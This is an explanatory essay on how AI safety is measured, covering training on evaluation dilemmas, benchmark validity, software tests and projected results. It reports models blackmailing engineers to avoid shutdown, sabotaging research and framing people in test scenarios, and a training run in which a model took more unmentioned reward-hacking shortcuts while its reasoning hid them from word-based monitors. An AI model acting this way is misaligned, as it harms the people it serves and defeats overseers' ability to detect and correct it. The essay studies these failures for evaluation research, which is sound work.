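Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a real case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main test averages how often a model commits blackmail, sabotages research and frames someone for a crime in such dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22%.

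The researchers first trained on data very close to the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an AI assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, and kept transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. In a second version, they added instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, then deleted those instructions before training on its responses. They also built a quite different dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

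| Extra training data | Size | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, assistant resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% shows that the test's design did not guarantee the result. About 10,000 examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the bad behavior.

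The last two rows look equally good, but they differed on a separate measure. The researchers ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a broader range of misbehavior, on the trained models. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on these held-out measures, while the advice dataset produced the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

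The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The audit is also automated and Anthropic's own, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that none of their tests detect. A low score on three temptations covers little of what an agent might do wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

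Training can also spoil a measure by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that gets a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the analysis, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its main figures.

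During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone monitoring only those words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

To combine these figures roughly, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in training and, judging by the features of its solutions, 126 late in training. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, so most of the 61% drop would have come from a change in wording.

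Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only two runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Scores that track something else

A score can mislead even when nobody has trained on it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. It concerns psychologists because they cannot observe a property such as intelligence directly and have to infer it from answers to questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that researchers who use a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts with a scoring method) similarly have to infer harmfulness from signs such as whether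 the model complied or gave usable details.

A safety test can score signs that don't track harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier findings that an apologetic opening alone can shift an automated judge's preferences by up to 98%, and that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A newer model's higher safety score may therefore partly reflect greater general capability.

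Weak construct validity seems to be common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, nearly all had some weakness in how they defined the concept being measured, turned it into a task or supported their claims. Avoiding every such weakness is a demanding standard, and a benchmark with one may still be useful. The review also mostly covered capability tests.

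Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks for safety specifically. They found that:

- 170 (81%) test only for risks that were known in advance, using fixed prompts or other predetermined triggers.
- 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of outputs that pass or fail.
- 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.
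- 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out.

These design facts don't show how wrong any particular score is, but the paper gives an example of how a pass rate can differ from risk. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues multiplied the share it didn't refuse by how often each topic comes up in a collection of real chatbot conversations. They got roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate, so similar refusal rates implied very different exposure.

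In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether the well-known HarmBench score measures a single thing. HarmBench is a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behavior, and a public leaderboard called HELM Safety includes it. Readers might naturally take the score to measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers also considered three other datasets on the leaderboard that might measure this tendency, but models passed 92% to 94% of those items on average, which left too little variation to study. The average on HarmBench was 67%.

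They used the results of 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench items. If a single tendency underlies the answers, one number per AI model, combined with facts about each item such as its difficulty, should predict well which items each AI model passes. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%. The simplest statistical model with one number per AI model gave the actual outcomes a probability of about 63% on geometric average. The best one with a single number reached about 72%, and one with three numbers reached about 77%. The three numbers correspond to the three types of item in HarmBench: direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

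One number therefore predicts a fair amount, but the evidence is against a single tendency. This matters when comparing models. A hypothetical model that refuses everything except the 100 copyright items would score 75%, and so would one that refuses everything except 100 of the 199 direct requests, which concern things such as chemical weapons and cybercrime. Few people would call the two equally safe.

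Stewart and colleagues also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated refusal ability. If only that ability mattered, the two groups should pass each item equally often, but on a few items they did not. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers instead matched models by their scores on the same type of item. This is consistent with the overall score mixing several abilities, although the researchers cannot rule out real differences between the developers.

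Khan and Hadfield-Menell took benchmarks apart in another way. They treated each of five safety benchmarks as a set of prompts plus a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and scale. They then ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts and applied every scorer to every set. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts comes from the scoring. For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

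| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | an answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | a high degree of compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | about 12% |

The five benchmarks do not necessarily measure the same thing, even though they all draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9). This was true for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

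They also checked whether the categories mean the same thing on different benchmarks. If "fraud" scores measure how models handle fraud, a benchmark's ranking of models on fraud should resemble other benchmarks' fraud rankings more than its own rankings on other harms. Only 4 of 10 categories met this condition. Agreement was better for concrete misuse, such as fraud and adult content, than for categories that depend on context, such as privacy, political campaigning and hate. This analysis is exploratory because it included so few models.

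### How much an imperfect score is worth

Every measurement is imperfect but still carries information, and the crossed experiment partly supports this. Gemma-2, the safest model on average, stayed among the three safest under every combination of prompts and scorer that the researchers ranked. Two models whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. The ranking leaves out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which rates nearly everything unsafe. The choice of benchmark mattered much more in the middle of the ranking, where one model specialized for finance moved across nine positions. A single benchmark can therefore identify a model with no safeguards, but a buyer choosing between two ordinary models would learn much less from it.

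The reply also leaves open how much information a score carries, which can't be determined from the score alone but can be with a second, independent measure. In the example of the shared judge, the human ratings can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much a pass from the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is harmless. The judge passes every harmless answer. Before training, it also passed 5 of the 15 harmful ones, so the ratio was 1 / (5/15) = 3. After training, it passed 11 of the 12 harmful ones, and the ratio fell to 1 / (11/12), or about 1.09. The judge was imperfect but useful before training and nearly useless afterward. The company could have discovered this by having people read a random sample of the answers the judge had passed.

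For scores that rank many models, the equivalent calculation uses correlations. In the simplest theory of measurement, each score is the true property plus an error, and the errors of two measures are unrelated. Then:

correlation between the two scores = (correlation of score 1 with the property) × (correlation of score 2 with the property)

If two equally good measures correlate at 0.64, each correlates at 0.8 with the property they are meant to measure. If they correlate at 0.09, each correlates with the property at only 0.3, and neither is much use for ranking models. This calculation assumes that the measures' errors are unrelated. Two automated judges built on the same language model may miss the same harmful answers, and two benchmarks may both reward general capability. Their scores would then agree for reasons unrelated to safety, and the calculation would overstate how good the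 measures are. A measure that relies on human raters, or on checking what an agent did to the files, is more likely to have different errors.

Researchers can also make a measure less independent without training on it, by using it to choose the best-scoring version. Suppose a team tries 20 training datasets, all of which leave a model misbehaving 10% of the time, and tests each resulting model on 100 scenarios. The best of the 20 will typically misbehave in about 5% of them. If the team retested that model on new scenarios, it should expect to see 10%. Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants of their datasets on the same three temptations. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to 3%, but it could easily decide between variants at 1% and 2%, a difference they treat as within the margin of error.

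## What do smoke checks and unit tests show about safety?

Researchers check a filter's code while getting it to run, before they can measure whether the filter stops harmful requests. Many papers report the results of these checks in sentences such as "All 214 tests pass".

### What a pass rules out

The hypothetical filter that blocks every request scoring above 0.8 can illustrate the usual kinds of check, starting with the weakest.

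A smoke check is a quick run showing that software starts and finishes without an obvious fault. Someone loads the filter, sends it one request and sees that it returns an answer. This rules out a missing file or a broken installation, but the check passes whatever the answer is. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure through which AI agents register and find each other, recommends that such a check separately record whether a service is reachable, whether a requested action succeeded, and whether the system then settled into the right state. A service can easily be reachable even when the action fails and the system ends up in the wrong state.

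A unit test runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. The filter paper's check that the blocking code refuses a score of 0.9 is a unit test, and it rules out some mistakes in that code.

A conformance test checks that a component obeys its written specification on chosen inputs. It can rule out more than a unit test, because other people can read the specification and the component may contain many pieces of code. How much more it rules out depends on the expected results. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's actions against a policy at four different places, using two separate policy engines. Its test suite replays recorded decisions through all of them. Some cases include the intended decision, so a wrong decision fails. The other cases require only that every route and both engines agree,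 so a system that always allowed every action would pass them.

A demonstration runs the whole system through a scenario from start to finish, so it can show that the parts work together, which tests of separate parts cannot. It usually covers far fewer inputs than a conformance suite, though, so it is better evidence that a system can do something than that it never does harm.

### From "all tests pass" to "the system is safe"

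*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns, in its instructions for a language model that checks another agent's work, that a passing test suite may have tested only a proxy. A proxy is a weaker check that a wrong answer could also pass, such as whether the program ran or whether its output has the right shape.

Likewise, in a safety argument, the tests show at best that a component meets its specification. Concluding that the system avoids the harm requires three more premises.

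Passing a test is evidence of safety only if the test's specification captures the harm. Otherwise, a harmful system can pass as easily as a harmless one. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 186 programming tasks, each asking for a feature that human programmers had once written with a security flaw. The requests described the features but did not mention security. With the most successful setup, which used the now old model Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions passed the functional tests, which check that the feature works. Only 11.8% also passed the security tests, so about four in five of the working solutions were vulnerable. In one case, an agent rebuilt the code that keeps users logged in to a website. The code read the maximum age of a session but never compared it with the session's actual age, so a stolen login would have worked indefinitely.

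Treating a passed test as evidence of safety assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. But people tend to test inputs they have already thought about, and attackers look for the others.

A component can work correctly and still have no control over what happens. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes software that manages the configuration files that tell coding agents what they may do. It translates one master file into the formats of seven coding tools. A translated file might correctly declare that an agent may not use the command line. Claude Code rejects tools that are not on the declared list, but according to Madatha, four of the seven (Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro) have little or no enforcement of such declarations while the agent is running. In those four, the translation can pass every test and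 the agent can still run commands.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, make a similar list for software in general. They distinguish a "requirement gap", between what people need and what the specification says, from a "model gap", between the assumed environment and the real one. They argue that testing against the specification cannot close either gap, because it doesn't check whether the specification and the assumptions were right. People have to approve the specification, and the assumptions have to be corrected through experience in use.

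### Papers that keep software checks apart from safety results

In a section titled "Implementation Conformance Testing", Madatha reports testing the software on three kinds of deliberate violation: 10 files altered after their contents had been recorded, 15 agents that declared tools they were not allowed to have, and 20 commands or file paths written to match the blocklist. The software caught all 45. Madatha notes that the hand-written detectors were matching inputs made for them to detect, and that the numbers "carry no information about field effectiveness or developer outcomes".

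That seems right, and slightly modest. The 20 blocklist cases are close to tautological, like the filter that its makers tested on its own patterns, but a bug could have made any of the 45 cases fail. All 45 are good evidence for the narrow claim that each mechanism works as specified. A table near the start of the paper lists each claim, its evidence and what is "Not claimed", which for the mechanisms is "Outcome superiority".

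The paper also surveys 10,008 public code repositories and finds that about 10% of the configuration files are exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. This is real-world evidence about the problem, but it doesn't show whether the software would help. The "Not claimed" column includes this limitation too.

*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) shows how to make a conformance test more informative. The researchers built Touba, a programming language in which each agent declares what it may do. In one test, a coordinating agent may delegate invoices to a clerk agent but may not itself write to the invoice register. The researchers scripted the coordinator's decisions, so no language model was involved.

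| Forbidden action | Result | Permitted control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator tries to write to the register. | refused, 0 entries | The coordinator delegates to the clerk. | 1 entry |
| The clerk writes after human approval, but without write permission. | refused, 0 entries | The same, with write permission | 1 entry |
| The clerk writes twice, with a limit of one. | second write refused, 1 entry | The same, with a limit of two | 2 entries |

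Each control changes only one thing. The controls rule out the possibility that the system wrote nothing because it was broken. Lo and colleagues also read the register afterward and separately counted how often the writing code ran, rather than relying on the software's own report of a refusal.

Lo and colleagues keep all this separate from a behavioral comparison, in which seven language models carried out seven business tasks using five methods, repeating each combination five times, for 1,225 runs. The models never proposed anything that Touba had to stop, so its logs contain no refusals and the runs provide no evidence about how well it stops things. They state that the evidence about refusals comes only from the scripted tests.

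The first premise also fails in the business runs. GPT-4o mini, using one version of Touba, failed the purchasing task all five times. Every action it took was allowed, and it got approval before placing each order, as the rules required, but the recorded values did not meet the conditions of the request.

Sometimes researchers check the analysis rather than the system. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, presents a small benchmark that tests whether models can tell an instruction from, for example, a quoted one. Before collecting further data, Reynolds ran the procedure on data labeled as fake to check file formats, figure layout, rater workload and decision thresholds. Reynolds notes that this run "isn't evidence about model or judge behaviour" and draws no finding from it.

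Reynolds is almost as careful with the real data, which are 54 answers from three models. The paper uses them to show that the procedure runs, not that one model is safer than another. A language model acting as judge returned correctly formatted labels for all 54 answers, so it would have scored perfectly on a check of format alone. But its risk label matched Reynolds's on none of the 11 answers that Reynolds had marked as carrying some safety risk. It also matched none of the 11 that Reynolds had marked as partial successes. These reference labels may contain errors, because Reynolds alone assigned them and also wrote the test items.

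### Demonstrations and placeholder tests

Other papers have less to report, and most say so. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which companies and universities can try out AI services under shared access rules. The platform includes a service for removing personal information from data before they go to outside AI providers. The only test file for this service is a default placeholder that, as the paper says, does not exercise the anonymization, so running it would not show whether names get removed.

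The team put more effort into access control. They tried unauthorized actions by hand, such as opening another organization's resources, and the platform rejected them. This is useful implementation evidence, though the paper doesn't say how many attempts they made. The part of the platform that approves requests for computing hardware wasn't connected to any real hardware, so Waseem and colleagues conclude that simulated governance can validate the logic of a workflow but not real enforcement.

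*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) demonstrates a system that lets a bank's staff and customers question and adjust an automated loan decision by talking to AI agents. The abstract reports that the system met 100% of its objectives. The evidence is a set of scripted dialogues and an inspection of the logs. In the script, a data scientist adds the customer's ZIP code to the loan model, a manager approves the change, a customer complains that this could disadvantage poorer neighborhoods, and an ethics manager has the ZIP code removed.

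The demonstration showed that the system passed the complaint to the right person and recorded what happened, but not that it can detect bias, because the script supplied the complaint. Before the complaint, the new model had gone into use without any objection from the system. Only one tool was fully operational, and the paper acknowledges that scripted scenarios and data from a single domain limit how far the results generalize, that it tested only two kinds of misalignment, and that claims about scale need stress testing.

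*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) includes measurements in its demonstrations. In its design, a component called the Safety Oracle scores whatever an AI system proposes to do, and people or other agents search for the Oracle's mistakes and patch them without retraining the AI. The first demonstration sampled a learned scoring function at 8,000 points in a three-dimensional space. At first, the function wrongly rewarded 4,927 points far from an expert's path. After 12 rounds of patches, it rewarded none of these points and still rewarded all 783 points near the path.

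This result was not guaranteed, since a simpler way of choosing patches had still not finished after 25 rounds. But the researchers found the mistakes and counted the remaining ones on the same grid of points, so the count of zero doesn't apply between those points.

The second demonstration used 15 fixed cases in which an assistant drafts replies to patients. At first the system referred 9 of the 15 (60%) to a human. After two updates it referred none. A system that allowed every reply would also refer none, so this result is informative only if the system still separated safe replies from unsafe ones. The paper reports that it did, but on the same 15 cases that had prompted the updates. Malomgré and Simoens call the whole evaluation an "executable architecture demonstration" and write that it does not establish production safety or clinical validity.

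### Showing that a test can fail

Researchers can check whether an unsafe system would fail a test by building such a system and testing it. The simplest way is to remove the safeguard and rerun the test. Suppose a chatbot has a filter, and no harmful answers get through in 1,000 attempts with the filter on. If none get through with the filter off either, the chatbot was refusing by itself or the test is broken. Either way, the result is not evidence that the filter works.

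Removing the whole safeguard identifies only the worst tests. A finer method is to introduce small faults one at a time. *EAST* (2026), a paper on safety testing for robots, describes this as a way to assess the testing itself. When the faults are changes to a program, programmers call the method mutation testing and each faulty version a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test catches.

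The table below applies this to the filter, which should block scores above 0.8 and nothing else, and to three possible unit tests.

| Fault put into the filter | Test 1: refuses 0.9 | Test 2: lets 0.7 through | Test 3: lets 0.8 through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | caught | missed | missed |
| Blocks only above 0.95 | caught | missed | missed |
| Blocks everything above 0.5 | missed | caught | caught |
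| Blocks everything | missed | caught | caught |
| Also blocks exactly 0.8 | missed | missed | caught |
| Scores requests at random | missed | missed | missed |

The first test alone has a mutation score of 2 in 6. It would accept a filter that blocks everything, but the second test catches this. The three tests together catch 5 of the 6 faults. More tests of this kind won't catch the last fault, because they pass a score directly to the blocking code and never use the part of the filter that produces scores. That part also has to recognize harmful requests. If the programmers had introduced faults only into the blocking code, they would have reported a mutation score of 100%.

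The method needs some changes for agents, because their behavior depends on more than code. Each fault in *AgentAssay* (2026) alters exactly one of four components: the prompt, the tools, the model or the context. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) concentrates on prompts. One agent writes faulty versions of another agent's instructions, and the researchers check whether the existing tests detect the faults.

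A mutant, a prompt changed to introduce a fault, may not change behavior, which leaves the tests nothing to find. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* therefore first runs a probe, a case designed to trigger the faulty behavior, and excludes any mutant that still behaves normally after several attempts. In its experiments, 87% of the intended faults took effect. Excluding mutants makes the score fairer, but it also gives the researchers some control over the denominator, so they should report how many they excluded.

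*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) proposes that engineers first corrupt the messages that pass between parts of the driving software, run the faulty versions in a simulator and add scenarios until the tests catch every fault that makes a difference. Only then would they test the original software. This order is sensible because it forces engineers to learn how much a pass would show before they see one. But the paper's claim that passing would imply that the software meets its safety requirements is too strong. Passing would show that the software is free of faults like those the engineers thought of introducing, at least in the simulated scenarios.

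Using real faults avoids some of this problem. Zhao and colleagues took faults from the history of public software projects, where a developer had later repaired each one and added tests for it. They accepted a task only if its tests gave the right result on three versions of the code.

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | must fail | must fail |
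| Feature present, with the original flaw | must pass | must fail |
| Flaw repaired | must pass | must pass |

The middle row shows that the security tests can detect a flaw that actually occurred and that the functional tests can't, since the flawed code passes them in every task.

A test may fail on the flawed version for the wrong reason, for example because it looks for a function with the name the original developer used. Five software engineers therefore read the security tests for the 200 tasks that had passed the automatic check. They judged that 6.5% of the tests checked for the original developer's solution rather than the security property. Another 44% tested the right property but might reject some unusual but secure solutions. The engineers rewrote tests of both kinds where they could, and 186 tasks remained.

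Tests that are too strict err in the opposite direction from tautological ones, but they also weaken the evidence a result provides, because they lower the probability that a secure solution passes and so lower the likelihood ratio. Such tests make agents look less secure than they are, so the low security figures would have been harder to believe without this review.

### Tests written by the builder

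AI agents now often write a program and its tests, run the tests and report that the program is ready. Sion and April argue that such tests alone should never count as evidence for release. They give three reasons. An agent may write code that passes the tests without meeting the specification. It may misread the specification, so that the code and the tests contain the same mistake. Or it may write correct code but test only the behavior it thought of.

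A preregistered study compared a model's tests of its own work with tests written by a second copy of the same model. It used three small web services, into which the researchers or other models had planted 46 faults. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote tests that caught 85.1% of the faults on average. The second copy, which had not seen the builder's work, first wrote tests from the specification alone and then added more after reading the code. Its tests caught 95.4%. The second copy did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on 1, and they tied on 34.

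The difference came from things the builder got right but did not test. In one service, a key that prevents duplicate payments has to belong to the user, not to the login session. The builder implemented this correctly every time but never tested it. In all ten trials, its tests missed the fault of tying the key to the session, as well as a similar fault, while the second copy caught them in six.

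These results support a milder conclusion than the principle. If correct programs always pass, passing a suite that catches 85.1% of faulty ones gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.149, or about 6.7, in favor of correctness, and passing one that catches 95.4% gives about 22. The builder's tests were therefore evidence about faults like the planted ones. They would provide no evidence about a misunderstanding the builder had put into both the code and the tests, but the study could not measure this because every program the builder wrote was correct.

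Using a model from another company as the verifier didn't help. It also caught 85.1%, but with only one pair of models tested, it's unclear whether this was due to the verifier's origin or its ability.

### What smoke checks are good for

Passing a smoke check barely raises the probability that a system is safe. Behavioral results are better evidence, but any of them may be the product of a bug if nobody has checked that the equipment works, which is why smoke checks are useful.

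Sion and April found such a bug in their own study after the runs had finished. Their software called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the correct reference version, and the software recorded each crash as a failed test. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. It hardly affected the comparison of planted faults, which excluded invalid tests, but it badly distorted the results for using tests as a condition for release. The second copy's tests had blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. With the bug fixed, they did so in 8.

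The problem came to light because the builder was told that its program had failed and replied that the tests were crashing. A smoke check that ran each new test once on the reference version, looking for crashes and not wrong answers, would have found it before the study began. Sion and April recommend that test-running software reject any test it cannot run instead of reporting a failure.

Simple checks can also rule out a dull explanation for an interesting result. In the business runs by Lo and colleagues, the two smallest OpenAI models completed fewer tasks with one version of Touba than with the other. Their responses were limited to 1,000 tokens each, so the models may have done worse with that version only because their answers were cut off. The researchers checked how all 7,129 recorded responses ended. None had reached the limit, and the longest response from either model with the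 worse version was 161 tokens.

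## What does a table of expected results show?

Unlike a software check, a table of expected results describes something that has not happened yet, though it may look like a table of measured results. The table below is made up for illustration and continues the example of the filter that blocked 870 of 1,000 harmful requests. In this example, versions trained on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples blocked 75%, 79%, 83% and 87% of requests in tests.

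| Claim about the filter | Expected result | Origin of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples will raise its block rate. | increase | A hypothesis with a direction |
| With 16,000 examples, it will block this share of harmful requests. | 91.0% | An extrapolation: each doubling so far has added 4 points |
| It will stop this share of attackers who get three tries each. | 65.9% | A model of the attack, in which the filter has a separate 87% chance of blocking each try |
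| It will block this share of harmful requests in Spanish. | 95.0% | An illustrative number that seemed plausible to the authors |

Without the last column, the three percentages look equally well founded. The 91.0% is based on four measurements and the fairly safe assumption that the trend continues for one more doubling. The 65.9% is 0.87 cubed, which would be right if the three tries were independent. But an attacker who resends the same request will get the same response each time, and the filter would then stop 87%. The 95.0% is only the result the authors would like to see. The hypothesis in the first row contains no number, but a fall in the block rate would refute it.

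*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calls the step from measured cases to unmeasured ones a projection and argues that each projection needs its own justification. Whether a benchmark is predictive therefore depends on what it is supposed to predict. The same score can be a good reason to expect similar performance on new questions written from the same template, but a poor reason to expect it on open-ended professional work.

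### Why precise figures look like measurements

Results sections normally report what the authors observed, so readers assume that every figure in one comes from an observation. Decimals strengthen that impression. A block rate of 91.0% requires at least 67 requests (61 blocked out of 67), so an experienced reader will assume the authors tested at least that many, when they only extrapolated from a trend. Readers would not infer a sample size from "about 90%". The "expected" label can also get lost when somebody copies the figure into an abstract or a comparison table. A placeholder value left in by mistake misleads readers in the same way.

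The *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025), which is about mathematical ability, not safety, contains a real table of this kind. Its supplement compares models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test across many subjects, with their scores on other benchmarks. It fits a straight line for each benchmark, using at most 13 models, and gives the predictions to two decimal places in a table captioned "Predicted scores at fixed HLE values".

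The caption is clear about what the numbers are, but the lines don't justify the decimals. The one for the benchmark MATH-500 comes from 11 models with a correlation of 0.49, which could easily be chance with so few (p is about 0.13). The line for AIME25, a set of competition problems, is:

predicted AIME25 score = 2.829 × HLE score + 34.09

The line's predicted AIME25 score reaches 100% at an HLE score of 23.3%. For a model that scored 50% on HLE, it would predict 175.54% on AIME25. The line may describe the models it came from reasonably well, but it is useless for much stronger ones.

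Researchers can check an extrapolation by predicting scores they already have. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this with BenchPress, a method that infers a model's scores on many benchmarks from its scores on a few. The method can work because the paper's 133 benchmarks share a good deal of information. The paper compares the inferred scores with measured ones and reports how the median error falls as BenchPress receives more of a model's real scores. Readers can use this error to judge how far off a prediction might be, at least for models that resemble the ones in the data. A safety evaluator may be most interested in a model that doesn't resemble them, for example because its developer trained it on one of the benchmarks, and a prediction can't easily replace a measurement for such a model.

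### Results from a simulated world

Some expected results come from a model of the system and its surroundings. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes software called MAP-AI that simulates many possible futures before it lets an AI system act. A scenario generator, written G, draws a possible world, which may include how the environment behaves, which tools are available and whether there are adversaries. The software runs the AI system's decision rule in each world and calculates:

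estimated probability of a violation = runs that break a constraint / all runs

An institution sets a limit on this probability and another on the average loss in the worst cases. The decision rule may operate only if it stays within both.

The estimate depends heavily on G. Suppose a decision rule breaks a constraint in 0.1% of ordinary worlds and in 20% of worlds with a determined attacker, and the limit is 1%. If G draws an attacker 1% of the time, the expected violation rate is 0.3%, and the rule is admissible. At 10%, the rate is 2.1%, and the rule is inadmissible. With 100,000 runs, the 95% interval around the 0.3% estimate would be about 0.27% to 0.33%. More runs would narrow the interval without making G more realistic, as with the filter that its makers tested on its own patterns.

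Duffey makes the dependence explicit by defining the distribution of outcomes as conditional on the decision rule and on G. Duffey uses simulated stress tests to argue that systems with equal predictive accuracy can behave very differently in rare cases. One simulated example is enough to show that this can happen, even if G is unrealistic, but it would not show how often real systems differ this way or that a particular system has a violation rate of 0.3%.

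For very rare failures, a projection may be the only number available. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working toward methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the computation a model has learned, such as the weights of its neural network. Researchers could then estimate the risk without having a single example of a catastrophe. They would still need to check the estimate, and the obvious place to start is with failures common enough to count.

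### Hypotheses without results

Several alignment papers list the results they expect from their proposals and state that the proposals are untested. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) describes a gate that stops AI agents from taking consequential actions outside boundaries that people have authorized in advance. After a stop, the system moves to a safe state, and an accountable person must authorize its recovery.

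Ahn calls the proposal "falsifiable" in the abstract because the paper includes definitions of outcomes, a set of tests and a design for a future comparison. Ahn also states there that the paper has no implementation, experimental data or numerical improvement to report. The paper's propositions are sorted into established findings from other sources, its own normative arguments, hypothetical engineering requirements and empirical claims that need future tests. Ahn states that any numerical illustrations are explanatory, which makes it difficult to mistake them for measurements.

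*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems internalize an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology. It states that no model has had this training and that its claims about behavior are hypotheses. In the planned comparison, the full worldview should reduce deception, covert harmful action and resistance to shutdown more than its separate components, matched controls and existing technical methods do. If one component alone reduced deception as much as the full worldview, that would count against the proposal.

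A list of hypotheses can be much looser than this. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025) presents a framework for people who make high-stakes decisions with an AI system's help. It leaves nine hypotheses for others to examine, although its title sounds like an accomplishment. The hypotheses appear in a section headed "Testable Hypotheses for Independent Validation", with a table of possible experiments and of findings that would count against each one. The first asks how quickly a person and an AI can reach a stable working relationship without losing safety or performance. This is a reasonable research question, but it has no expected answer, so it cannot turn out wrong. Another hypothesis is easier to refute, because the authors would have to revise their claim if decisions made with the framework turned out no better than similar ones made without it. Even then, somebody has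 to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

Openly invented curves can also be useful in arguments. One person might sketch alignment improving steadily as AI becomes more capable. A critic might redraw the sketch with the same rise in measured alignment and a second line showing actual alignment falling. Neither has any data, but the drawings show that they disagree about what the tests miss, and that another good test score would not settle the matter. They should still agree on the axes, because a straight line means steady improvement on an ordinary scale but exponential improvement on a logarithmic one.

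### How accurate are predictions?

A prediction can be weak evidence that a method works if the people making it have a good record. But suppose researchers predict success for 95% of the methods that later work and for 90% of those that later fail. Their prediction of success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and should barely change anyone's confidence in the method. These numbers are invented, but authors seldom propose a method they expect to fail, so the real ratio may well be close to 1.

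*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) collects cases from programming and medicine that have both an expectation and a later measurement to compare it with.

| What people expected AI to do | Expectation | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Change the time experienced programmers need for a task | 24% less | 19% more |
| Save clinicians time on notes, using a tool called DAX | 5 minutes per encounter | about 46 seconds per patient |
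| Tell patients with sepsis from others (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |

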